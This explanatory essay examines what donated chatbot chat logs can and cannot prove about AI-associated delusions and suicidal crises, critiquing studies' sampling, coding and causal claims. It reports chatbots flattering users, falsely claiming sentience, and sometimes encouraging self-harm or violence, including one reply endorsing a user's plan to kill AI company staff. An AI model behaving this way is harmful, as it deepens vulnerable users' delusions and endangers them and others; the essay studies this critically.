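# What donated chat logs from affected users can and cannot establish about AI harms

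## What are donated chat logs, and what would count as showing harm?

A chat log is the stored text of a user's conversations with a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. A heavy user's log can contain tens of thousands of messages. Since 2025, people who believe a chatbot harmed them, and the families of people who fell ill or died, have been giving logs to researchers, support groups, clinicians, reporters and lawyers. Researchers use the term "data donation" for voluntarily handing over one's own platform records. The harms in question are mostly delusions and suicidal crises. The logs are valuable because they give one of the closest views available outside the AI companies of what chatbots and distressed users write to each other, but it is much less clear what they prove.

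### How a log reaches a researcher

To donate chat logs, a user exports the history from their chatbot account and uploads the file. A Stanford University team collects these files through a survey. On the front page of its recruitment site, SPIRALS, the team asks, "Have you had a harmful experience with a chatbot?", and visitors can describe the experience with or without adding transcripts. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) ran the survey from September 2025 to January 2026 for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* and obtained usable logs from 19 users. (An LLM, or large language model, is the system that generates a chatbot's text.) The researchers advertised in public announcements, on a private social media site and by word of mouth, and journalists referred some participants.

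Other logs in the study came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit support group, which had names and other identifiers removed before the researchers saw the text. Etienne Brisson, a Canadian business coach, started the group in 2025 after a relative became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and spent three weeks in hospital. Patriquin's *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* dates the launch to the end of March, while Futurism puts it in the summer. Brisson began by searching Reddit for posts about similar experiences. He recalled in Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) that he wrote to about 25 people in the first week and got around ten answers, six of which involved a death or a hospital stay. By March 2026 he counted 350 submitted cases. The group vets newcomers because trolls disrupted its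 early versions, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*.

The press had a large part in this, because readers learn from its coverage what harm from a chatbot looks like, and some of them may become donors. Rolling Stone, the New York Times, Futurism and the Wall Street Journal ran stories about chatbot delusions between May and August 2025. In November, two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. One of the plaintiffs was Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto who had come to believe that he and ChatGPT had created a new mathematics that could break encryption. Brooks had told his story to the New York Times that summer. Michigan Public reports that a man in upstate New York, who was then trying to rescue what he believed was a sentient ChatGPT from its creator, read the article, recognised himself in it and joined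 the support group.

Clinicians and lawyers get logs in other ways. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) is a case report by psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, who read the patient's ChatGPT history while writing it. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) suggests that clinicians go through excerpts with the patient. After 16-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, his family searched for his chatbot conversations, and parts of them became public through the family's lawsuit. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that advised the family's lawyers, contrasts donated logs with platform telemetry, the usage data that a company gathers from all or a sample of its users. Telemetry covers ordinary users as well as harmed ones, but outsiders see it only on the company's terms. Users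 can donate logs without the company's permission, but the Center concedes that these may represent only the kind of user who donates.

### Seven claims

"The logs show that chatbots harm people" can mean at least seven different things. They run roughly from what a reader can check in the log to what no log contains:

1. The chatbot sent a certain message. A genuine log settles this by itself.
2. A pattern recurs within the log. Perhaps the chatbot agrees with the user in most of its replies. Somebody has to write down what counts as agreeing and then apply the rule to thousands of messages.
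3. Harm followed. The user may mention it, but a hospital admission or a lost job happens outside the log.
4. The chatbot made a difference to this person, who would have fared better with a different chatbot or none.
5. Chatbots raise the risk of the harm across a population.
6. Risk rises with use, so that six hours a day is more dangerous than ten minutes.
7. A given number of people are affected, out of so many users, in a week or a year.

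The order is only rough. Epidemiologists could show that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer without being able to say which smokers would otherwise have stayed well. Similarly, a chatbot could raise the average risk of illness even if its effect in every individual case remained arguable. It could also affect individuals without changing the average, for example by making one user ill and keeping another well.

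People easily slide from claiming a correlation to claiming a cause. Moore and colleagues write that their work shows correlations and that research on causes has yet to come. But the university's own news story was headlined *When AI relationships trigger 'delusional spirals'*, which implies causation. The story also misreported the 19 users as 19 conversations, when their logs contained 4,761 conversations.

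### Delusion, psychosis and the word "associated"

Researchers need to define the harm before they can say that it followed. A delusion is a fixed belief that a person keeps despite contrary evidence. Psychosis is a wider syndrome. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a narrative review from June 2026, defines it as a clinically significant distortion of reality that appears mainly as delusions or hallucinations, often with disorganised thought and speech. Olisaeloka and colleagues note that hallucinations and disordered thinking appear far less often than delusions in the chatbot reports. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions" to "AI psychosis" because the phrase names a symptom without implying a diagnosis.

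Even a delusion is hard to identify from a log. Coders mark a message as endorsing one when they judge that its text affirms an impossible or highly implausible belief, but this doesn't show that the belief was fixed, as the textbook definition requires. Brooks finally gave his up after he took ChatGPT's claims to Google's Gemini and eventually got the reply that none of it was possible. A psychiatrist would want to know a good deal more before calling that a delusion in the textbook sense. Brooks calls the episode the most traumatic thing in his life, so the harm he reports does not depend on the diagnosis.

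Many clinicians also say "AI-associated" psychosis where headlines use "AI-induced". "Associated" means only that the psychosis and the chatbot use occurred together, not that the chatbot caused the psychosis. Nobody yet knows how the two are connected, as the UCSF psychiatrist Karthik Sarma explains in López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review from September 2026, similarly defines "AI-related psychosis" as new or worsening symptoms that coincide in time with AI use.

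*Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) uses a stronger definition, reserving "AI-associated delusions" for persistent false beliefs that user and chatbot build up together through sustained interaction. That may well describe what happens, but anyone who counts cases this way has already assumed that the chatbot contributed.

### Symptom, trigger or aggravator

Sarma describes three ways in which heavy chatbot use and psychosis could be connected. The use may be a symptom, as with a patient of Sarma's who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, though the showers do not cause the mania. The chatbot may trigger psychosis in someone who was never predisposed to it, much as sleep loss or certain drugs can. Or it may aggravate an illness that was already coming, so that it starts sooner or is more severe.

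The showers are an example of reverse causation, in which the illness produces the behaviour. Similarly, people in a first episode of psychosis often type queries about their delusional perceptions into search engines, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (August 2026). They can now type them into a chatbot instead. We would expect such a person's chat log to be full of delusional messages, whatever the chatbot wrote back.

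In Harvard's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, describes a hypothetical person who is developing schizophrenia and comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Without the chatbot, this person would probably develop schizophrenia anyway. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person with a different chatbot, or with none. Someone whose headache fades an hour after taking a tablet cannot check whether it would have faded anyway, because they cannot go through the same hour again without the tablet.

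The best candidates for cases in which a chatbot triggered mental illness are people with no history of it. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, who developed severe mania with delusions over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and a full-time job. Østergaard thinks the case supports the view that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The case is suggestive, but bipolar disorder often first appears at about that age without any chatbot use, and one case history cannot rule out that explanation. Torous, who calls the chatbot's role in such cases the "catalyst", thinks it is very rare and very hard to prove.

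Making an illness worse would also count as harm. Torous gives the example of a patient who is managing a known illness until a fake romance with a chatbot keeps them up all night. A chatbot has made a difference if it brings on a breakdown two years early, or puts someone in hospital who would have coped at home. Arguing that the person would have become ill anyway answers the claim that the chatbot created the illness, but not the claim that it made the illness worse.

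Another problem is confounding, where a third factor produces both the supposed cause and the harm. People who carry cigarette lighters get more lung cancer than people who don't, because they are more likely to smoke. With chatbots, the obvious third factor is lack of sleep. Someone awake at four in the morning has more time to use a chatbot, and sleeplessness can by itself bring on psychosis in a person who is prone to it. Pierre and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. She first used the chatbot after a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call, and she was also taking a prescribed stimulant and had a history of depression. The sleep she lost before using the chatbot is a typical confounder. But she then spent another sleepless night talking to it, and if the conversation kept her awake, that lost sleep was part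 of how the chatbot harmed her. The timestamps in a log show that a user was awake, but they don't show whether the chatbot was the reason.

Pierre and colleagues list other facts that a careful clinical history might reveal and a press report might omit: a family history of psychosis, recent trauma, cannabis use, and a long-standing interest in the paranormal. Donors may not mention these to a chatbot either. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, which should supply some of the missing information.

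### Twenty donors

In an invented example, 20 people who developed delusions donate their logs, and the chatbot validates the user's beliefs in 16 of the logs (80%). To interpret that figure, we would need to know how often the chatbot validated the beliefs of users who came to no harm, and the sample includes no such users.

So add 100 unharmed users, and imagine two worlds. In one, chatbots validated 80 of the 100. In the other they validated 20.

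| Group | Validated | Not validated | Odds of validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed donors, in both worlds | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Unharmed users, first world | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| Unharmed users, second world | 20 | 80 | 0.25 |

The odds ratio is the odds of validation among harmed users divided by the odds among unharmed users. In the first world it is 4 ÷ 4 = 1, which means no association, because chatbots validate harmed and unharmed users at the same high rate. In the second world it is 4 ÷ 0.25 = 16, a very strong association. If chatbots validated half of the unharmed users, the ratio would be 4. If they validated 90%, it would be about 0.44, meaning validation was more common among people who stayed well. The same 20 donated logs are consistent with all four ratios.

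This problem is called selection on the outcome. It means choosing cases because the harm occurred, which leaves no unharmed users to compare with. Nearly all the patients in a burns unit would say they own a kettle, but so would nearly everyone in the street outside. Brisson's first replies have the same defect. The ten answers included six deaths or hospital stays, but they don't show that chatbots kill or hospitalize 60% of their users, because Brisson had looked for people with bad experiences.

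The first world is fairly plausible. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite research in which popular models validated users 50% more than humans did, a finding about chatbots in general rather than about people who became ill. Someone who grew deluded while a chatbot kept disagreeing has little reason to answer an advertisement about harmful chatbot experiences, so the 16 in 20 may be too high for harmed users as a whole. Even an odds ratio of 16 would not establish causation, because deluded people may press a chatbot until it agrees.

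Claims about the amount of use have a similar problem. A dose-response relationship is a change in risk as the amount or intensity of exposure changes, as when three hours in the sun burn the skin worse than one. It is good evidence of a cause when little else varies with the dose, but a good deal else varies with chatbot use. For example, mania can increase use by keeping a person awake and typing.

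Estimating how many people are affected requires a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a defined population over a defined period, such as broken legs per thousand skiers in a season. The Human Line Project's 350 cases are a count without a defined population. OpenAI does give a rate, estimating that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, but NPR could not verify the figure, and it would include people who were ill before they used ChatGPT. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (October 2026) reports a rate of 0.013% for "AI psychosis" among patients with a psychosis diagnosis in the records of one large US medical system, and states that its design cannot establish causation. Neither percentage is therefore the share of users whom a chatbot made ill.

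## What have studies of donated logs found, and how far can their coding be trusted?

The main study of logs from people who report harm is still the one Moore and colleagues presented at a computing conference in 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported its findings for Futurism in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*. The study covers 391,562 messages, but they come from only 19 people. One person's log supplies 121,415 of them, or 31%. Five people donated a single conversation each, and the shortest has 125 messages.

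The researchers usually calculate a percentage for each user and then average across users, so that the heaviest users don't dominate the results. This is reasonable, but it gives the 125-message log the same weight as one nearly a thousand times longer.

### Who is in the sample

In nine of the 19 logs, the user discussed pseudoscientific theories with the chatbot, such as a way to travel faster than light. Nine contain discussions of whether AI is sentient, and six contain rituals, such as a special greeting that one user invented to check that the chatbot was still the same one. Another user fell in love with a character from a screenplay they were writing with the chatbot. A third believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

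All 19 logs contain signs of delusional thinking, but that follows from how the researchers chose them. They left out any log that did not appear to show delusions, along with eight logs in other languages and files that were hard to parse, such as images. They do not say how many logs they dropped for showing no delusions. The number could be too small to matter, or large enough that most of the people who sent in a log had some other kind of problem. Either way, the study can't show how common delusions are among people who report harm from chatbots, let alone among chatbot users in general. Leaving out logs without delusions also raises the averages, including Moore and colleagues' estimate that users expressed delusions in 15.5% of their messages.

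Many people could have problems other than delusions. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 written accounts that the Human Line Project gathered through a web form. About half came from the affected people and the rest from relatives, partners and friends. Raters with clinical experience judged delusions to be clearly present in 102 accounts (55.1%). The accounts were brief, and some writers may not have mentioned a delusion. But a study that kept only the clear cases would exclude the other 83 accounts, whose writers also believed that a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them.

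Recruitment also affects which logs are donated. To answer an advertisement about harmful chatbot experiences, people must first decide that their own experience was harmful, and someone still convinced of having a cosmic mission is unlikely to do so. In the accounts that Morrin and colleagues read, raters recorded a loss of insight (not recognising that one's beliefs are false or a sign of illness) 37.9 percentage points more often when someone else described the affected person than when people described themselves. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people who lack insight may not recognise or report what is happening to them, though relatives may also write in about more severe cases. We should therefore expect most people who donate their own logs to have at least partly come out of the delusion.

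### From messages to codes

Five of the researchers read samples of the logs, along with the three complete logs they had at that stage, and listed behaviours that looked important. The team started with 53 candidate codes and cut them to 28. Each code is a written description of one kind of message, with examples that fit and examples that don't. Some codes apply to the user's messages and some to the chatbot's. The codes fall into five groups: sycophancy (the chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user), delusional content, romantic or friendly attachment, self-harm and violence, and the user's mental health.

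The team chose codes partly for how worrying the behaviour was and partly for how often it appeared in the logs, so the codes were unlikely to be rare in those same logs.

The 391,562 messages were too many to label by hand, so the researchers used Google's Gemini 3 Flash as an LLM annotator, a language model that labels messages according to a written codebook. For each code, the model read a message along with the three before it and scored how well the message matched the code, from 0 to 10. Most codes required a score of at least 7 to count as a match, but those about self-harm and violence, and a few others, required at least 9.

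The annotator sees only three earlier messages as context, so it can mistake a declaration of love in a screenplay for a sincere one if the scene began forty messages earlier. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to help it separate roleplay from sincere statements, but they acknowledge that it still makes mistakes.

To check the annotator, seven of the authors labelled 560 messages by hand without seeing its labels, with three people reading each message. For each code, the sample included ten messages that the annotator had marked as matches and ten chosen at random. The table gives the results for some of the codes. The middle column is an average across users. The last column counts the flagged messages in this sample that at least two of the three human coders also marked.

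| Code | Share of messages flagged | Flags that humans confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
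| Chatbot encourages or enables violence | 0.1% | 3 of 10 |
| Chatbot encourages or enables self-harm | Under 0.1% | 3 of 10 |

### Flattery and claims of sentience

The best-known result is that more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. The preprint's introduction gives a figure of more than 80%, but its main chart and the team's later summary both give 70%. Most of these messages were flagged for affirming or encouraging the user, and the human coders confirmed most of those flags. The evidence for grander flattery is weaker. One chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". But the annotator also flagged a reply that called a user's painting "incredibly profound and deeply symbolic", and two of the three human coders disagreed. The annotator flagged 37.5% of the chatbots' messages for ascribing grand significance, but if only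 4 in 13 of those flags are right, the figure falls to about 12%.

Some of what the study counts as sycophancy is fairly ordinary. Good listeners, for example, restate what someone has said to show that they have understood it. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that several of their codes describe behaviour that also occurs in conversations without delusions.

The results on sentience are among the most solid in the study. Chatbots claimed or implied that they had feelings or consciousness in 21.2% of their messages, and at least once in 18 of the 19 logs. All 19 users at some point wrote as if the chatbot were sentient. But the code is broad enough to cover both "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence", which is a false statement about the software, and "I believe in you, with every ounce of my soul", which many readers would take as a figure of speech.

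The preprint reports in one place that all 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, and in another that 15 did. An appendix probably explains the difference, since it shows that 15 users had at least five messages flagged for romantic interest. The other four may have had only one or two, which would be weak evidence because a quarter of the flags in the hand-labelled sample were wrong. The figure of 15 is safer to quote, and it is the only one Moore and colleagues give in the summary they posted with the reference to the published paper.

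Moore told Harrison Dupré that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals. The coding supports "encourage" in the sense that chatbots wrote many encouraging replies to people with delusions. It doesn't show whether those replies played a role in the spirals, because no code measures what would have happened without them.

### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

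Two of the researchers read every user message that the annotator had flagged for either of two sensitive codes, suicidal thoughts and violent thoughts. They kept 69 of the 81 suicidal flags (85%) and 82 of the 133 violent ones (62%). In the hand-labelled sample, 8 of 10 flags had been correct for each code. The full review's figure for violence was 18 percentage points lower, which shows how inaccurate a check of ten flags can be.

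The count of 69 is better read as a minimum, because the annotator may have missed some suicidal messages. The two researchers removed false alarms from the flagged messages but did not search the unflagged ones, and the cutoff of nine makes misses more likely. The code also excludes past suicidal thoughts and anything not explicit.

Moore and colleagues looked at the three messages that followed each suicidal or violent message. After suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9% of cases, or about seven of the 69, it encouraged or enabled self-harm. After violent messages, it validated the user's feelings in 59.6% of cases, discouraged violence in 16.7% and encouraged it in 33.3%.

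The preprint gives two different values for the last of these figures. Its main text says that chatbots encouraged violence in 17% of cases, but its chart shows 33.3%. In their later summary, Moore and colleagues give 33.3% for encouraging violence and 16.7% for discouraging it, so the preprint's main text probably reports the figure for discouraging violence by mistake.

Even the corrected 33.3% is less certain than it looks, because the two researchers reread the users' messages but not the chatbot's replies. For the replies, the study relies on the annotator, and human coders confirmed only 3 of its 10 flags for encouraging violence. The coders disagreed about one flagged message, which was about a science-fiction weapon with a safety net. A flagged reply that comes straight after a threat is more likely to be a real case than one from anywhere in the logs, so it would be wrong to apply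 the 3-in-10 rate and cut 33.3% to 10%. But the paper doesn't report any check of the 27 or 28 replies behind the figure, which two people could read in an afternoon.

A handful of people probably sent most of these messages. Only three users sent more than four of the suicidal messages, and only two sent more than four of the violent ones. If one of those two had not donated their logs, the 33.3% figure might have been quite different.

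Some uses of the logs don't depend on how reliable the coding is. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her, and that if he still wanted to burn them afterwards, he should "do it with her beside you". Anyone who reads that reply can see what is wrong with it, and we don't need statistics about coders to establish that the chatbot sent it.

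### How well the coders agreed

Researchers usually report agreement between coders as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. In the 560 hand-labelled messages, the annotator and the human majority gave the same answer 77.9% of the time. The annotator answered yes for 53% of the messages and the humans for 34%. If each had given that many yeses at random, they would have agreed about 49% of the time. The observed 77.9% is 57% of the way from 49% to 100%, which gives the reported kappa of .566.

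The human coders agreed with each other only slightly better, with a kappa of .613. All were study authors who knew the codebook well, so outsiders might agree less. The study by Morrin and colleagues had the same problem: its raters had clinical experience, and their kappa was .52 on whether an account described delusions at all. A better language model would not solve this, because its coding can't be more accurate than the human judgements that define the right answer.

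Agreement also varies widely between codes, which an average does not show. The annotator's kappa was .886 for claims of sentience and .898 for romantic interest from the chatbot. Moore and colleagues single out the code for chatbots that misrepresent their abilities, for example by promising to do something they cannot do. Their main text gives a kappa of .08 for the annotator and .45 for the humans on this code, but their appendix gives .250 and .384. The appendix also gives the annotator a kappa of only .028 for chatbots expressing friendship. Each of these figures comes from 20 messages, so one or two changed answers could change it substantially, and I would not attach much meaning to the second decimal place.

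The code for chatbots dismissing evidence against the user's beliefs has no real validation. The annotator flagged 6,145 messages for it, but none of the 20 messages in that code's sample had a flag at the researchers' final cutoff, so the human coders had no flags to confirm or reject.

### Correcting the share of delusional messages

You can correct a figure for the annotator's mistakes if you know the annotator's precision (the share of flagged messages that are true cases) and recall (the share of true cases that were flagged). For users endorsing delusions, precision in the sample was .67 (8 of 12) and recall was .80 (8 of 10).

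Take 1,000 user messages. At the reported rate of 15.5%, the annotator flags 155 of them. If two thirds of the flags are right, about 103 of these messages really do express a delusion. If those 103 are 80% of all the delusional messages, the total is 103 ÷ 0.80, or about 129. The corrected rate is therefore 12.9%, a little below the reported one:

corrected rate = flagged rate × precision ÷ recall = 15.5% × 0.667 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 12.9%

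The full sample overstates the annotator's recall, because half of its messages were included for having already been marked as matches by the annotator. With all codes pooled, recall is .958 in the full sample but only .760 in the random half, and precision falls from .612 to .388.

For the delusion code, the sample contained eight messages that the annotator had not flagged, and the human coders judged two of them delusional. If a quarter of all unflagged messages were delusional, the annotator would have missed about 211 delusional messages among the 845 it left unflagged in our 1,000. Adding the 103 it found gives about 314, or 31% of all messages. Recall would then be roughly one third rather than .80.

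Eight messages are far too few to establish a rate of 31%, and ten are too few to establish a recall of .80. The same sample is compatible with a corrected rate slightly below the published one and with a rate twice as high. The researchers could narrow this range by reading a few hundred unflagged messages drawn at random. Moore and colleagues recommend using their tool only for broad statistics or to pick out messages for people to read.

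### What the file leaves out

Even perfect coding would describe only the text in the file. Moore and colleagues could not tell which model nine of the 19 users had talked to. Eight users sent PDFs or Word documents, which lack the model labels in ChatGPT's own export files. These were mostly short logs, with about 6% of the messages, so the missing labels matter more for comparing users than for the overall totals. But they also affect *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which replayed short stretches of the same logs to other chatbots. The original model was unknown for 26% of those stretches.

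Where the researchers know the model, it is usually GPT-4o (81.0%) or GPT-5 (11.8%), both of which OpenAI has since replaced. Even a known model name does not identify the version that wrote a reply. As Morrin and colleagues note, OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. Replies from before and after that update could both be labeled "gpt-4o", and researchers cannot tell them apart in a PDF without timestamps.

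That month, ChatGPT also gained the ability to remember earlier chats. When a chatbot brings up a user's divine mission in a seemingly new conversation, it may be drawing on something the user wrote weeks before. ChatGPT's export files contain some material that can influence a reply without appearing on the user's screen, such as system messages and context. Moore and colleagues removed this material before their analysis.

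The researchers also reduced each conversation to a single branch, normally the one the user was on last. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a tree, which branches whenever a user edits an earlier message or asks for a new reply. If someone asked about a theory, got a sceptical answer, and kept asking for new replies until the chatbot agreed, the analysed version would show the chatbot agreeing straight away. This would make the chatbot look more compliant than it was and the user less insistent. Researchers could fix this, at least for the donors who sent the original export files.

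Deleted chats and conversations on other accounts are harder to recover. For example, Allan Brooks's ChatGPT log would not show why he gave up his mathematical theory unless he had pasted his exchange with Gemini into ChatGPT.

The logs also come with very little medical information. Only four participants gave any demographic details, and the study has no official diagnoses. However, in 15 of the 19 logs, the annotator flagged at least five messages in which the user reported having a mental disorder. Human coders confirmed only 6 of 10 such flags, and the code includes past illnesses, self-diagnosis and conditions such as ADHD. The flags are still a sign that many of these users had, or thought they had, a mental health condition. The logs can't establish whether the condition was relevant, or whether it came before the chatbot use.

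### Interviews with the same people

Researchers can fill some of these gaps by asking the users. Members of Moore's team interviewed many of the donors, and *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first nine interviews, each of which lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Moore and colleagues also report that journalists had investigated some of the cases and confirmed that events in the logs took place.

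The interviewees often began with practical tasks, such as creative work, and drifted into emotional support, roleplay or intense collaboration on a theory. Several came to believe that the chatbot was alive. Much of this matches the logs. The interviews also cover events that a chat log may not record. People lost sleep and money, fell out with those around them, contacted outsiders about their discoveries and tried to patent them. Some rejected their families' concerns.

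This helps confirm that the donors were sincere and that at least some of the messages were not fiction. The corroboration is only partial, though, because the log and the interview come from the same person. The research teams also overlap. According to *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, the poster for the interview study, the participants came from an online community for people who have been through such spirals. Members of a support group talk to each other and may come to describe their experiences in similar terms. One interviewee said that the chatbot was "planting seeds of grandiosity". This person was interpreting the experience afterward, and we can't tell whether they would have put it that way before joining the group.

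Yang and colleagues argue that "delusion" and "psychosis" are colloquial names for a mixed set of experiences, and they call for clearer terms. By April 2026 they had interviewed 15 people. Accounts from spouses, employers or doctors would be better evidence of what happened offline, because those people saw the same events from a different perspective.

### Donors who were not recruited as victims

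Another Stanford group collected donated logs without specifically recruiting people who had been harmed. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied US adults who use Character.AI, a platform where people talk to chatbots with invented personalities. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the 2,836 people who enrolled, 1,417 were eligible, having used the platform for over a month and talked to at least three different chatbots. A total of 1,131 completed the survey, and 237 of these (21%) also donated chats for an extra $20. The donated chats contain 464,687 messages in 4,664 sessions. This collection is larger than that of Moore and colleagues and comes from twelve times as many people.

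Romance and distress are also common in these chats. Romantic or intimate roleplay occurred in 68.0% of the sessions, and users sought emotional or social support in 80.3%. Among conversations in which users disclosed a lot about themselves, 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. People go to Character.AI partly for romantic roleplay, so we can't assume that ChatGPT users behave the same way. Still, many users who weren't recruited for having been harmed write romantic messages, so such messages in a harmed user's log are weak evidence that romance with a chatbot caused the harm.

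The survey also measured well-being with six questions on topics such as life satisfaction and loneliness. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored lower than people who used them mainly for other purposes (regression coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). Zhang and colleagues also measured companionship from users' descriptions of their favourite chatbot and from the donated chats, and both measures were negatively associated with well-being (−0.32 and −0.27).

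The results for heavy use were less consistent. In the survey, people who used chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being overall, but the analysis of the donated chats found no clear association. When the researchers measured companionship use by people's stated main purpose, it was associated with especially low well-being among intensive users. With the other two measures, they found no statistically significant difference of this kind.

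Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the link with companionship. Relying on a chatbot for company may get people out of the habit of turning to other people, or unhappy people may be more likely to seek company from a chatbot. Their survey measured everyone once, so it can't separate the two. Stanford HAI's headline, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, covers only the possibility that the chatbot causes the harm.

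This design provides information about the people who did not donate. The researchers had survey answers from all 1,131 participants, so they could model who chose to donate and adjust the results with a Heckman selection model. Moore and colleagues could not do this because they know nothing about the people who saw their advertisement and ignored it. The adjustment is limited, though, because donors picked which chats to share, and the survey answers don't show what was in the chats they held back. Donors also had to install a browser extension and download files, which probably put off people who are less comfortable with computers.

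Human annotators agreed with the language model 93% of the time on what a session was for. This figure can't be compared with the 77.9% in the delusion study, partly because it is easier to tell whether a whole session was about companionship than whether a single message expresses a delusion. The annotators' instructions also differed. Zhang and colleagues asked theirs whether the model's answer was accurate, and people are more likely to accept an answer that is already in front of them. The annotators in the delusion study gave their own answers without seeing the model's.

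### The missing comparison

To find out whether chatbots treated the 19 users unusually, someone would have to apply the same 28 codes to the logs of ordinary users. Nobody seems to have done so. *DelusionEval* uses 16 of the codes, but on logs from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals, and the stretches it uses were chosen because the chatbot behaved badly in them.

Other researchers have logs from more ordinary users but measure different things. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) uses 155 transcripts from 130 users of Character.AI and Replika, a companion app. Of the 303 users surveyed, 167 agreed to donate, but 37 of them sent only screenshots. The study measures emotional overreliance, not delusions. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) measures sycophancy, but it scores whole conversations on eight items, including whether the assistant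 was enthusiastic. Moore and colleagues labelled single messages, so the study has no figure comparable to their 70%.

The study by Moore and colleagues fills in the row for harmed users in the earlier example with 20 donors, but leaves the row for unharmed users empty. The researchers warn against using their codes to separate delusional logs from other logs. But they have published the codebook and the annotation tool, so anyone with permission to analyse ordinary ChatGPT histories could apply the same codes to them. The codes for chatbots that claim sentience or express romantic interest would be a good place to start, because the annotator's agreement with the human coders was among the highest for those codes.

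## Can the order of messages show who drove a delusion?

The donated logs include no unharmed users for comparison, but they show the order of the messages. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used that order in *The Dynamics of Delusion* to estimate how strongly users and chatbots influenced each other. They had 390,447 messages from 19 people, evidently the collection Moore and colleagues had coded, and used the same labels for whether a message endorsed a delusion.

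### Echo or amplification

On one account, the user's delusion develops independently and the chatbot merely echoes it. People with psychosis have long believed that television presenters were talking about them, but psychiatrists don't conclude that television made them ill. Unlike a television, a chatbot replies to the user, but its agreement doesn't prove that it influenced the delusion. Mehta and colleagues point out that users might have kept their beliefs even if the chatbot had contradicted them, since contradicting a psychotic patient is known to be a poor remedy. Allan Brooks's exchange with Gemini suggests that contradiction sometimes works, at least on people who may not be psychotic.

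*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the other account, in which the user and the chatbot reinforce each other in a loop. A user voices a suspicion, and the chatbot validates it, because developers train chatbots partly on human ratings that reward agreement. The user grows more confident and says so. The chatbot's next reply depends on the whole conversation, including that more confident message, so it goes further too. Dohnány and colleagues expect the loop to be stronger in people with psychosis, who tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence, and in isolated people, who are likely to spend longer with a chatbot.

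*Folie à deux* is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share, classically because a psychotic person has passed it to a close companion. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that the comparison is more figurative than accurate, since a chatbot has no insanity to pass on. The two main diagnostic manuals no longer list folie à deux as a separate diagnosis. These are mostly objections to the name, and the loop between user and chatbot could exist whatever it is called.

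Dohnány and colleagues' evidence comes from simulated conversations between copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One copy played a more or less paranoid user whose team had gone to lunch without them. Another played the chatbot, with one of six personas that ranged from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing, and a third rated each message for paranoia. Across the 300 conversations, paranoia on either side predicted paranoia in the other side's next message (coefficients of 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot). This is some evidence about how chatbots behave, but a language model playing a paranoid person may be easier or harder to sway than a real person. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

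### Granger causality

Mehta and colleagues say the best test would be to recreate the phenomenon in an experiment, but they rule this out as highly unethical. They instead used Granger causality, which the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969. One series of measurements Granger-causes a second if the past of both series together predicts the second better than its own past alone.

A user's recent messages help predict whether their next one will endorse a delusion, because someone who was writing about a divine mission a minute ago will probably continue. If adding the chatbot's recent messages improves the prediction, the chatbot's messages Granger-cause the user's.

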